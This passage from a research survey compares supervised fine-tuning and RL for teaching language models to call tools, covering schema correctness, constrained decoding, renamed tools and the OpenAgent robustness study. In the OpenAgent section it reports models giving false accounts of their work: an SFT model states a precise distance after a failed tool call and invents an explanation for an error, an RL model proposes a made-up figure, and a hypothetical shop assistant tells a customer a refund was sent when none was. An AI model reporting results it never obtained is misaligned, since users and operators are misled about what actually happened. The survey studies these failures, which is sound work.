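Even with such judgements, it isn't obvious why RL is necessary. In the usual preference pipeline, a developer fits a reward model to pairs of responses, then runs RL against it. DPO fits the policy directly to the same pairs. The reward model is only a function of the pairs, and samples from the policy contain no new human judgements, so using a reward model can lose information but can't add any. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same policy if reward models and policies can express the same things and the optimisation is exact.

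In practice, RL-style training does better than offline training, and experiments on summarising text tested possible reasons. Both arms used the DPO loss, the same starting model and the same original preferences. The offline arm trained on those preferences directly, while the online arm used them to train a reward model, which then ranked fresh samples from the policy. The online arm performed better, and even a finished offline DPO model improved after one round of online training. Nearly tripling the number of prompts used to generate fresh samples made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that extra samples merely make the optimisation easier. Online training also improved the offline DPO model when all the preference data came from a single narrow source.

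The explanation that held up best is that, for many problems, a rule that recognises a good answer is simpler than a policy that produces one, so a model can learn the rule from fewer examples. RL then searches only among policies that are good by some simple rule, whereas direct fitting searches among all policies. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which supports this explanation. The evidence comes from one task and fairly small models, and the authors present the explanation as the one they failed to refute.

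Tool use should show such a gap clearly, because checking that the shop's database holds one new refund of 39 euros takes a line of code, while getting there takes a conversation and several calls. The information argument against RL is also weaker here than in summarisation. The theory of Swamy and colleagues treats generation as adding tokens to a text, so running the policy reveals nothing new. But a policy that calls tools gets answers from outside software, and can discover rules, such as the thirty-day limit on refunds, that may be missing from both the demonstrations and the schema. A programmer's checker also adds new information, whereas a reward model only repackages old preferences. Filtered SFT can use the same tool results and the same checker, so these advantages come from trying actions and scoring the results, and only partly from RL as an algorithm.

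### Three verdicts

A model may lack one of the properties of good tool use after SFT for any of three reasons, and each requires a different remedy.

A model may have a fault because its demonstrations lack something it needs to learn. Someone who has never run the model could then fix the fault by writing or selecting better demonstrations. For example, the shop's agents used a second screen that the model can't see, so the developer can re-record the transcripts with the agents restricted to what the model will see. Similarly, if a model fails when developers rename tools or add new ones because its demonstrations included too few tools, the developer can add demonstrations with more tools.

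The second verdict is that the imitation objective cannot express what the developer wants. The developer can say which of two outcomes is worse, or by how much, but a set of target actions cannot record that information. The 39-euro and 390-euro refunds are the clearest example. This verdict also covers behaviour that a program can recognise but no available demonstrator can produce. Preference pairs or rewards add the missing comparison.

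In the remaining cases, SFT can teach the behaviour, but only with on-policy labels. The loss is adequate, but the right targets depend on which states the model reaches or which facts it can already produce correctly, so the developer has to run the model to obtain them. Examples include when to search and what to do after the model's typical mistakes. DAgger, model-specific targets and filtered SFT on the model's own attempts all provide such labels. RL provides a related signal because it runs the model during training.

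## Call format and schema

Imitation teaches well-formed calls more easily than any other property of good tool use. Results on call format are easy to misread, though, because "correct call" can mean three different things and a single score often mixes them.

### Three levels of correctness

A call parses if software can read it in the agreed notation, usually JSON. One missing bracket is enough to make it fail.

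A call fits the schema if it names a listed tool, includes every required argument, gives each argument the declared type, and puts nested fields inside the right object, such as a postcode inside an address. If a response contains parallel calls, each must fit its own tool's schema. Xu and colleagues write $\mathcal{U}_d$ for the set of valid argument objects of tool $d$, so a call to $d$ with arguments $u$ fits the schema when $u \in \mathcal{U}_d$.

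A call has the right values if its arguments are the ones this particular request needs. For the cracked kettle, which cost 39 euros, the following call parses and fits the schema:

```json
{"name": "refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "4417", "amount": 3900}}
```

The call would pay the customer 3,900 euros instead of 39, because the model wrote the price in cents. The schema specifies "In euros" only in a text description meant for the model. A validator checks that `amount` is a number, so it accepts 3900.

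A program can check that a call parses and fits the schema using only the call and the schema, but checking the values requires facts about the order. Developers can put some of these facts into the schema. Once `get_order` has returned the price, the shop's software could add a maximum of 39 to the schema for `refund`, and the call above would then fail validation. A schema written in advance can't contain the right maximum for every order.

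BFCL's single-turn score covers all three levels at once, so a low one doesn't show which of them a model has trouble with.

### Why format suits imitation

Parsing and schema fit meet all three premises from the previous section. The coverage premise holds because nearly every demonstration contains a call, even though the demonstrations may miss many of the ways a conversation can go wrong. The information premise holds because the schema is in the model's context, so the demonstrator needs no extra information to see that `amount` is a number. There is also no trade-off, since a malformed call fails and has no advantage to offset that. The right format is the same for every model, so a stronger teacher's calls are suitable targets for a weaker student.

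None of this extends automatically to the values. Some RL runs destroy the learned format, as the section on combining training methods describes.

### Constrained decoding

A developer can also guarantee parsing and schema fit without any training. In constrained decoding, software turns the schema into a grammar. Before the model samples each token, the software sets to zero the probability of every token that would make a valid call impossible. After `"amount":`, for example, it allows a digit and blocks a quotation mark. The remaining probabilities are then scaled up to sum to one:

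$$P_C(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{P(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{Z_t} \quad \text{for } y_t \in A_t,$$

where $A_t$ is the set of allowed tokens and $Z_t$ is the total probability that the model gave them. Unless generation hits a length limit first, the result parses and fits the schema.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) derives a reassuring consequence. If the correct call $y^*$ satisfies the grammar, its probability becomes

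$$P_C(y^*) = \frac{P(y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \;\ge\; P(y^*),$$

because no $Z_t$ is larger than 1. The argument fails if the grammar excludes the right response. A grammar that permits only calls to the declared tools does exactly that when the assistant ought to ask for an order number, and *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) studies the effect of such grammars on declining.

The same scaling also makes wrong but valid calls more likely. Suppose the model gives 50% probability to an amount of 39, 20% to 390 and 30% to the words "full price", with each value treated as a single option. Under the constraint, the probability of the correct refund of 39 euros rises to 71%, and that of a 390-euro refund rises to 29%. Without the constraint, the shop's software would reject "full price" and no money would move. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which measures this trade-off in small models, concludes that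 constraints hurt when "they convert visible format failures into valid wrong decisions".

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured both effects on simple Python questions from BFCL. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time, so the constraint didn't change their shares of correct calls, which were only 55.5% and 54.5%. For Qwen3-8B, the constraint raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. This is consistent with the constraint fixing the format of some calls that were otherwise right, without correcting the wrong ones. The scores look low compared with other BFCL measurements of the same model family, so the differences between constrained and unconstrained results are more informative than the scores themselves.

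Constrained decoding also doesn't prevent a model from choosing the wrong tool. *Brief Is Better* (2026) used it to limit models to the names of the available functions, so they could not invent names. With no reasoning before the call, a 1.5-billion-parameter model still picked a wrong function in 24.5% of cases, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so in 9.5%.

Speed is no longer much of an objection to constrained decoding. Verma found that JSON constraints slowed a current serving engine by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27, having expected a factor of at least 2. The effect on accuracy is less predictable. In Verma's tests, enforcing a JSON grammar lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that constraints raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75% but lowered Hermes-4-405B's from 92.5% to 35.0%.

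The inequality above concerns one exact string, so these losses don't contradict it. Many strings usually lead to a right answer, including some in which the model reasons first, and a grammar that requires the answer immediately excludes those. *The Constraint Tax* supports this explanation, since accuracy improved when the schema had a field for a rationale or when the constraint began only after some free text. It can't be the full explanation, because one small model's accuracy also changed with the serving engine. For tool calls, it makes sense to let the model reason freely and constrain only the call.

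### How small a model, and how few examples

Constrained decoding is optional for a specialised model, because even a very small one can learn the format from demonstrations. In December 2025, Google released FunctionGemma, a 270-million-parameter model small enough to run on a phone, as a base for further training. Google's *FunctionGemma* announcement reports that fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on a set of phone actions from 58% to 85%.

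Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026), in *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, added fifteen functions, such as sending a text message and setting the screen brightness. A stronger model generated about 9,500 example conversations, and a program checked each call against the schemas. They held out a tenth of the examples for testing and ran ordinary SFT for two passes over the rest. Without constrained decoding, the share of test items with the right function names rose from 48.8% to 100%, and the share with the right names and exactly the right arguments rose from 29.3% to 76.5%. The remaining mismatches were harmless, mostly optional true-or-false arguments that the model left out and the phone's software filled in. Counting such calls as correct brought the score for names and arguments together to 100%.

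The test conversations came from the same generator as the training data, so this result shows how easily a model can learn a fixed list of functions but is little evidence of how it handles others. Google's version, specialised for seven kinds of phone action, scored 17.2% on the fifteen new functions, below the 29.3% of the model it started from. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee suspect that it had become overconfident in the calls it was trained on. Training on both datasets together gave 76.5% on the new functions and 82.3% on Google's functions, compared with 90.3% for the specialised version.

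This recipe dates from 2024, when APIGen, the source of the 60,000-example xLAM dataset, and ToolACE generated tool definitions and dialogues automatically and kept only the examples that passed checks of format, execution and meaning. As evidence about format, those datasets are now mainly of historical interest, because recent small models can already format calls when they are released. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) measured 88.0 for Qwen3-4B on BFCL's non-live single-turn group before fine-tuning it. After fine-tuning on a mixture that included filtered public tool-use data, it scored 84.8. Without the filter, the score fell to 31.4 because refusal templates in the public data had taught the model not to call tools, a problem covered in the section on abstaining.

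Recent measurements of single calls show better schema compliance than Xu and colleagues imply by still counting it among the common weaknesses of general-purpose models. Most of the remaining errors in these calls are in the argument values.

### Arguments in the wrong language

*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with RL on this kind of error. A customer asks in Spanish to add gluten-free bread to an order ("Añade pan sin gluten a mi pedido"). The model picks the right function but fills in `item` with the English "gluten-free bread". The call parses and fits the schema, but a search of a shop's Spanish catalogue may not find the product.

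They translated BFCL into several languages and selected 832 turns for training and testing. A turn qualified if an argument had to be in the other language or if an untrained model had made the error on it, so the selection partly explains the low starting scores. The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on Spanish alone. For RL, a language model judged the language of each argument value against the reference call. If the function and argument names were right, the reward was the average of those judgements.

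Before training, the model chose the right function in 91.5% of turns on the split with more overlap between training and test functions. Whenever it did, it supplied all the required argument names. But the arguments were in the right language in only 52.3% of turns, and the full call matched the reference in 32.3%, allowing for small differences in wording. Training therefore had little room to improve the model's use of the schema, and most of the possible gains were in the argument values.

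The table gives the percentage of full-call matches, except in the last column, which gives accuracy on school mathematics problems in English from the multilingual test MGSM.

| Training | More overlap, equal budget | More overlap, best checkpoint | Less overlap, equal budget | English mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | – | 22.2 | 70.8 |
| SFT | 40.4 | 67.4 | 26.8 | 62.2 |
| GRPO | 51.5 | 55.3 | 42.7 | 70.4 |
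| SFT, then GRPO | 54.0 | 61.3 | 45.6 | 65.6 |

SFT outperforms RL when each method is represented by the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that did best on validation data, but RL looks clearly better when both have equal training budgets. Choosing the best checkpoint raises SFT's score by 27 points and GRPO's by fewer than 4, which suggests that the equal budget had stopped SFT at a poor checkpoint. The equal-budget comparison alone would have made RL seem necessary for this problem.

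The 12-point lead for SFT is uncertain because the paper also reports a score of 66.9 for GRPO with the same reward design, measured at its best checkpoint in a comparison of two RL algorithms. The paper doesn't explain why this differs from 55.3. It is safer to conclude that SFT did at least as well as RL on this split.

On the split meant to test unseen functions, GRPO beat SFT by 16 points at equal budget, compared with 11 on the other split. Chauhan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that RL teaches a more general rule of matching the user's language. They may be right, but they report no best-checkpoint scores for full-call match on this split, and choosing checkpoints reversed the ranking on the other. The two splits are also more alike than their purposes suggest. Only 17% of test items on one split and 6% on the other needed a function that had appeared in training, so most of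 SFT's 67.4% also came from functions absent from its training data. In Italian, Dutch and French, which neither method trained on, the arguments were in the right language about equally often after SFT (57.9%) and GRPO (57.7%), up from 45.6%.

RL did preserve existing skills clearly better. SFT lowered accuracy on English mathematics by 8.6 points, while GRPO lowered it by 0.4. After SFT, accuracy rose slightly in Spanish and fell by about 5 points in Japanese, and the average over five languages fell from 67.2% to 64.7%. Running GRPO after SFT recovered only part of the English loss.

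It isn't surprising that SFT could fix the language error. Each training example had a known correct call, and the RL reward measured closeness to that same call, so RL had no extra information about the right values. RL's results also depended heavily on how finely the reward graded each call. GRPO reached 43.3% at its best checkpoint when the reward distinguished little more than perfect calls from failures, and 55.3% when it scored each argument separately. Instructing the untrained model to keep the user's language raised full matches only from 32.3% to 36.1%, so demonstrations taught something that this instruction did not. In the terms of the previous section, the original fault was mostly a gap in the data, and fewer than 832 examples closed much of it.

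### When a keyword changes after training

The hardest test of format is a change in notation. Suppose every demonstration puts a call's arguments under the key `args`, but new software later requires `arguments`, and the new prompt states this key. During training, the model could have learned to copy the key from the prompt or memorised `args`. Both give the same low loss, so only testing the model on the changed prompt can show which it learned.

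Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, tested this change on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They had trained one copy with SFT and another with GRPO to answer questions about places in Beijing using twelve tools. After the switch from `args` to `arguments`, the SFT model's accuracy went from 82.3% to 81.6% and the GRPO model's from 91.4% to 92.4%. Changing the parameters of individual tools also did little harm, and the SFT model kept between 98.6% and 99.5% of its accuracy. New or misleading tool names did much more harm, as the next section discusses.

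This was a mild version of the problem because the new key, `arguments`, is part of Qwen's own tool-call format, which the model had learned before the experiment. Even the untrained model did slightly better with the new key, scoring 31.8% against 29.3% with the old one.

A larger change in call format can break an SFT model. *STAR* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on JSON calls and tested it on ACEBench, a benchmark that expects calls in the style of Python code. Performance collapsed after ordinary SFT, but not after a combination of distillation and RL. Because the combined method changed both the teacher's signal and the use of rewards, the comparison doesn't show that RL was necessary.

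RL-trained models can fail in the same way. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained models with RL in a simulated household where an action looked like `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`. They then merged thirteen tools into five, so the same action became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. Models trained with only one-line tool descriptions lost much of their performance, even though some had done about as well as the others before the change. Models adapted better if their training prompts had included fuller descriptions or a list of the tools valid at each step. Adaptation seems to depend on whether training encourages the model to read the interface. For SFT, the natural remedy is to vary the keywords and notation across demonstrations, so that memorising one format no longer works.

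Software can also handle much of the change. A constrained decoder built from the new schema will write `arguments` whatever the demonstrations contained. Where constrained decoding isn't available, a validator can return its error report to the model for one more try. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested such a repair step with Qwen3.5-9B on 200 BFCL questions, after renaming parameters, adding outdated examples to the descriptions and adding distractor tools. Repair raised accuracy from 58.0% to 80.5% but used 47% more tokens. Repeating the altered prompt without the error report raised accuracy by only about 2 points. The validator caught all 45 calls that the changes had broken, and the model repaired 33 of them.

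## Choosing the right tool, including tools not seen in training

A model can infer what a tool does from the name and description in its schema. In most training data the two agree, so a model can learn to rely on either. Which one it relies on matters when a developer renames a tool or changes what it does. Suppose the shop's new software keeps `refund` but changes its description to "Log a refund request for a manager to review", and adds `return_payment`, described as "Pay money back to the customer for one order". An assistant that relies on the name will call `refund` and tell the customer that the 39 euros are on their way, although no money has moved.

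### Names and descriptions

Choosing by description can be defined exactly. Let $r$ be a renaming, which replaces the tools' names with other distinct strings and leaves the rest of each schema alone. A policy chooses by description if, for every request $q$, every tool name $n$ and every renaming $r$,

$$\pi_\theta(r(n) \mid q, r(\mathcal{T})) = \pi_\theta(n \mid q, \mathcal{T}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(n \mid q, \mathcal{T})$ is the probability of calling the tool named $n$. Under such a policy, renaming the tools changes only the name in the call. The policy must also change its choice when a description changes but the name stays the same, as with `refund` above. Most developers don't need a policy that ignores names completely, because a good name is useful when the description is vague.

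As with the keys `args` and `arguments`, a model that reads the tool descriptions and one that has memorised the tool names get the same SFT loss on ordinary demonstrations, because those demonstrations include no case where choosing a tool by its name gives the wrong answer.

### Function masking

One way to supply such cases is to make the names useless. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, call this function masking. During SFT they replace the names of functions and parameters with random strings, and make the same replacements in the target call. They also randomise default values and state them in the parameter descriptions. The shop's `refund` tool might then look like this:

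```json
{
  "name": "x7Kq",
  "description": "Pay money back to the customer for one order.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "b2": {"type": "string", "description": "The order number"},
      "v9": {"type": "number", "description": "In euros"}
    },
    "required": ["b2", "v9"]
  }
}
```

The target becomes a call to `x7Kq` with `b2` set to "4417" and `v9` set to 39. A model can predict that call only by reading the descriptions, which means masking depends on their quality. The original schema had no description for `order_id` because the name seemed clear enough, so the developer has to write one before masking.

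The idea came from a test of xLAM-1B-fc, a small model that Salesforce had fine-tuned for function calling. When Lin, Wen and colleagues masked the names in the test questions, its performance dropped sharply, although the descriptions still contained all the necessary information. Their own model, trained with masked names, lost much less. They also describe how parameter names can mislead. A model that has learned `timeout` as a whole number of seconds may keep writing 10 when a new tool's description requires the string "10s".

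They then applied their recipe to DeepSeek-Coder-7B, the base model for Salesforce's xLAM-7B-fc. The new model averaged 85.4 for picking the right function across five sets of test questions from other sources, compared with 72.6 for xLAM-7B-fc. The measure is F1, which penalises both missing and unnecessary calls. The difference can't be credited to masking alone, because the recipe also added 7,500 examples in which no function fitted the request, and the xLAM series had gone through preference training as well as SFT.

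A smaller experiment isolates masking better. Lin, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B on one dataset, Seal-Tools, and varied the share of masked examples. With more masking, the model learned Seal-Tools more slowly but did better on API-Bank, a different benchmark. This would be expected if names are a shortcut that works on familiar tools and fails on others.

### The dispute over memorisation

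Choosing tools by familiar names is an example of a broader criticism of SFT, that it memorizes rather than generalizes. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on text and image tasks. SFT did well on tasks like those in training but often failed when the instructions or the images changed. Models trained with RL after an initial round of SFT performed better under these changes.

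Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and traced much of it to the training prompts. They used two games. In General Points, which comes from the earlier paper, the model combines four cards into a formula that equals 24. The prompt gives the value of the face cards, which was always 10 in training but different in some tests. In Sokoban, the model pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The training prompts used the names up, down, left and right for the moves, while the tests used numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols. Renaming a move is much like renaming a tool, because the prompt gives both the new name and its meaning.

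After SFT on 3,981 single moves, the Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles and none of those with renamed moves. Lin, Sang and colleagues tested whether it had memorised solutions and understood nothing, or could still play but ignored the new names. In a "fake environment", they told the model to answer with the numbers 1 to 4, but the game accepted only the old words, so a model that followed the prompt would fail every time. The SFT model solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play and was ignoring the move names in the prompt, which had never varied in training. Early in training, the models had mostly used the new names correctly, but they lost this ability as SFT went on.

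The remedy was to vary that part of the prompt. For each Sokoban example, Lin, Sang and colleagues named the moves with four randomly drawn words, which is a form of function masking. In the card game, they trained with several values for the face cards. They also tried demonstrations with written reasoning before the answer. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates in per cent. A range covers several versions of a test.

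| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Moves renamed | Larger grid, two boxes | Fake environment | Cards, as trained | Face cards worth 5 or 7 | Face cards worth 11 to 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 93 | 61 | 23–25 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91 | 84–92 | 9 | 0 | 78 | 70–71 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT, reasoning | 100 | 22–80 | 28 | 3 | 95 | 90 | 86 | 26 |
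| SFT, both | 100 | 97–100 | 40 | 0 | 96 | 93 | 89 | 29 |
| Brief SFT, then RL | 90 | 55–76 | 10 | 0 | 93 | 80–87 | 80 | 22 |

Varied prompts almost eliminated the failure on renamed moves but didn't help with harder puzzles. Reasoning helped with the harder puzzles, and combining it with varied prompts worked at least as well as RL on every test in the table.

The case against the slogan is weaker for the harder puzzles than for the renamed moves. The reasoning in the demonstrations came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin, Sang and colleagues had first trained with RL on each game. They kept only the attempts that gave correct answers. SFT passed on what RL had found, so the results don't show that a developer could have done without RL. The varied prompts didn't require an RL-trained model. The RL results were also uneven. On Llama-3.1-8B, RL reached only 43% on ordinary Sokoban, which makes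 it a poor baseline there, but it beat the best SFT model on five-card problems by 37% to 23%.

Fixed prompts also don't explain every failure. In the card game, the Qwen model trained on answers alone fell from 61% to about 24% when the face cards were worth 5 or 7. But it solved only 1% of problems in the fake environment, so the drop wasn't caused by the model still using the old value of 10.

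Lin, Sang and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by penalising changes to the model's weights, but this worked less well than changing the training data. For Llama on Sokoban, the strongest penalty raised success with renamed moves from zero to between 48% and 67%, but lowered success on ordinary puzzles from 92% to 77%.

### The OpenAgent study

Choosing among four moves in a game is very different from choosing among tools. Lv and colleagues, whose result on renamed argument keys appears in the previous section, ran the most detailed test of the same question for tool use. In their setting, called OpenAgent, an agent is trained on one fixed set of tools and requests, then tested on changes to either.

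In their software sandbox, random strings replace the names and phone numbers of the Beijing places so that the model can't answer from memory. Most of the twelve tools turn one piece of information into another, such as a phone number into a name or a name into coordinates. Others calculate distances and ticket prices. Questions take up to six calls, and nearly 40% take three or more. Lv and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 800 steps of SFT and the other with 280 steps of GRPO, both on 6,050 examples. They tested both copies on 880 questions about places absent from training. The GRPO reward was 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 for correct format.

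They then changed the environment in four tiers. "Perception" covers the wording of requests and tool schemas, "interaction" covers what the tools return, and "reasoning" covers the rules tools follow and the order in which they work. "Internalization" covers a move to another domain and tasks that have become impossible. The table shows percentage accuracy for some of the changes. Where a change affects a single tool, the figures are for the adult ticket price.

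| Tier | Change | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Perception | Request surrounded by irrelevant chat | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Perception | Tool has a random name | 21.6 | 66.8 | 79.2 |
| Perception | Old name now belongs to a different function | 20.6 | 40.8 | 64.3 |
| Interaction | Tool returns nothing | 18.1 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| Interaction | Error message names a replacement tool | 23.2 | 48.9 | 88.5 |
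| Reasoning | Discount rate in the description changes | 28.0 | 68.9 | 92.3 |
| Reasoning | Tools depend on each other in reverse order | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Internalization | Medical registration in place of maps | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

The misleading name, which Lv and colleagues call a semantic trap, is closest to the shop's changed `refund`. The familiar `get_adult_cost_by_name` stays on the list but is now described as calculating only service fees. A new tool, `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, provides the ticket price. The SFT model lost half of its accuracy and called the old tool at a rate of 23%, compared with 5% for the RL model and under 2% for the untrained one.

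Lv and colleagues conclude that SFT makes a model rely on tool names, while RL makes it rely on tool descriptions. Their figures support the claim about SFT better than the claim about RL. In the trap, the RL model lost 29.6% of its original accuracy, almost the same as the 29.8% lost by the untrained model. RL therefore seems to have preserved a skill the model already had, while SFT damaged it.

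When Lv and colleagues gave three tools random names, the SFT model lost between 17% and 27% of its accuracy, about the same as the untrained model's 21% to 26%. The RL model lost between almost nothing and 13%. So after SFT, the model could still use descriptions about as well as before when the familiar name was gone, but it did much worse when the familiar name was still available and wrong. For a developer, reusing an old name for a new function is therefore riskier than inventing a new name.

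According to the study, robustness also declines as training continues. In the trap, this was true of RL, which lost 18% of its accuracy on the price tool at step 40 and 30% at step 280. SFT became more robust, losing 68% at step 200 and 50% at step 800.

The SFT model behaved the same way when Lv and colleagues added shortcuts that did the work of two existing tools in one call. Its accuracy barely changed, because the existing tools still worked, but its rate of calls to the shortcuts was only about 1%, compared with 4% to 15% for the RL model and 6% to 28% for the untrained model.

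The SFT model also tended not to adapt when a tool's reply contained new instructions. In one example, the distance tool returned an error with a new requirement, `mode=3`. The RL model repeated the call with the new value. The SFT model mentioned the error, made up an explanation of the new mode and looked up an unrelated phone number. Lv and colleagues suggest that clean demonstrations teach a model to ignore feedback, since every tool result in them confirms the plan. This is a version of the coverage problem that causes compounding errors.

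RL did not generalise better in every test. When irrelevant chat surrounded the request, the RL model lost a third of its accuracy and the SFT model lost less than a tenth. When requests were reworded, the RL model's accuracy fell to 74.8% and the SFT model's to 78.3%. When the documentation reversed the order in which the tools depended on each other, both trained models lost about half of their accuracy, while an untrained model lost less than a third. The trained models often followed the order from training.

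Both methods also failed when a necessary tool broke down and had no substitute. The untrained model refused to answer in 12.2% of such cases and the SFT model in 0.2%. In Lv and colleagues' examples, the SFT model reported a precise distance as though the call had worked. The RL model identified the tool as unavailable, then sometimes proposed 10,000 metres "for the sake of this exercise". Every training task had an answer, so RL never rewarded declining to answer.

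### A supervised remedy

If the demonstrations are at fault, better demonstrations should help. Lv and colleagues tested this with what they call perturbation-augmented fine-tuning. It keeps the ordinary SFT loss and replaces 30% of the clean examples with altered ones of three kinds:

- In the feedback examples, a tool returns something unexpected, such as a notice that a value is out of date, and the demonstration shows the corrected call.
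- In the solvability examples, a tool fails for good and the demonstration ends with a refusal.
- In the naming examples, another model has reworded the tools' names and documentation or added noise to them.

They applied the remedy to the hardest test in each tier. The first three columns of results give the change in accuracy relative to the unaltered environment, and the last gives the share of impossible tasks that the model refused. All the models were trained for 800 steps.

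| Training data | Misleading name | Replacement tool | Reversed dependencies | Refusal after fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| With feedback examples | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| With solvability examples | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| With naming examples | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| With all three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Each kind of example mainly fixed the failure it targeted. Solvability examples taught the model to refuse impossible tasks and did little else, while feedback examples taught it to follow a redirection but not to refuse. Naming examples helped with misleading names and, more surprisingly, with reversed dependencies, perhaps because both tests require the model to read the documentation again. Feedback examples alone also reduced the loss from misleading names from 50.4 to 30.1, even though they didn't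 change any names. The share of altered examples mattered less than having all three kinds. When the share was 20% or 40% instead of 30%, the model still refused more than 90% of the impossible tasks, and its loss on misleading names stayed below 7.

The 50.4 is a percentage of the model's original accuracy, not a number of percentage points. It matches the result for the ticket price tool, where accuracy fell about 41 points, from 82.3% to 40.8%. The starting figures for the next two columns are harder to trace. In the study's detailed results, reversing the dependencies cut accuracy from 82.3% to 39.7%, which is a much larger loss than 28.0, whether measured in points or as a percentage of the original accuracy. Naming a replacement tool lowered the SFT model's accuracy by 21% to 41%, depending on the tool, which is less than 45.3. The pattern across the rows is therefore more trustworthy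 than the exact sizes of the drops.

Even so, every row used the same loss function, and changing the data removed most of each failure. In this case, relying on familiar names came from a gap in the demonstrations and was not an unavoidable result of the SFT loss. The result doesn't show that SFT handles change better than RL, because the RL model never trained in an altered environment.

Some of the altered training examples also resembled the tests. Lv and colleagues generated the alterations automatically, without using the test set's specific variations, but both sets included notices redirecting the model to another tool and unrecoverable errors. Since each kind of example mostly fixed its own kind of failure, developers should expect little protection against kinds of changes missing from the training examples.

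The study is also limited in scale, covering one 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 and twelve tools that query a single small database. A larger model may start out reading more reliably, and choosing among hundreds of overlapping tools is harder. The two training runs also differed in learning rate as well as method, with the rate for SFT thirty times that for RL. A higher rate can move a model further from its starting point, and much of the damage here was to abilities the model had before these runs.

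To check whether the sandbox was responsible for the differences between SFT and RL, Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service from the mapping company Amap and retrained both models on real results. The main differences reappeared, including the near-absence of refusals after SFT. The check covered only one tool and did not include the supervised remedy.

### ToolRL and Tool-N1

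Many papers on RL for tool use start from the premise that imitation doesn't prepare models for new tools. *MATCH* (2026) states that imitation "generalizes poorly to unseen tools and unfamiliar argument structures" and cites Tool-N1. Tool-N1 and ToolRL are two widely cited comparisons of SFT and RL on general tool use. Both trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, tested them on BFCL and concluded that RL was better, but they reported advantages of very different sizes.

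In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) used 4,000 examples for both methods. A quarter were masked examples from Hammer, so the SFT models also had some practice with meaningless names. The table gives overall percentage accuracy on version 3 of BFCL.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4 | 40.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 | 36.5 | 58.4 |
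| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, RL leads by 22 points. For Llama, there is no difference on BFCL, but RL leads by 15 points on API-Bank. Qian and colleagues also tested the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on calls in programming languages absent from the training data, and GRPO again did best.

Both methods used the same training examples, but the SFT targets may not have included reasoning comparable to the thoughts the RL models had to write before each call. In their main text, Qian and colleagues describe the SFT baseline only as trained on the same data points. If the SFT targets lacked such reasoning, the comparison mixes the effect of rewards with the effect of thinking first.

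The SFT run may also have been a poor one. It left the 7-billion-parameter model worse than before training, and cut its score on BFCL's non-live calls from 66.0 to 45.2. In the runs that used only 400 examples for SFT, the published results for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models are identical in six of seven columns, which looks like a copying error. The 22-point lead shows that RL worked well, but it is weak evidence about what SFT can achieve.

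Zhang, Dong and colleagues controlled for reasoning in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*. They had DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, work through single-turn problems from the ToolACE dataset and kept the 5,518 cases in which it made the correct call. They then trained a Qwen2.5 model on these problems in several ways. The scores are averages over BFCL's non-live and live groups.

| Training | Half of the data | All of the data |
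|---|---|---|
| SFT on the calls alone | 81.0 | 81.5 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and calls | 81.5 | 82.7 |
| RL | 83.0 | 83.2 |

When the problems are matched and both methods include reasoning, RL scores half a point higher than SFT. The two BFCL groups contain about 2,500 questions, so chance alone gives each score a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, and the gap could easily be noise. With half of the data, the gap is 1.5 points, which may mean that RL needs fewer examples. The methods still differ in the source of the reasoning, since the SFT model was trained on another model's reasoning and the RL model developed its own.

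Zhang and colleagues also report a much larger lead of 6.4 points over an 8-billion-parameter xLAM model, which they describe as SFT on the same data source. But another group built that model, and the comparison doesn't hold the base model or the rest of the training constant. Most of the advantage disappears in the matched comparison.

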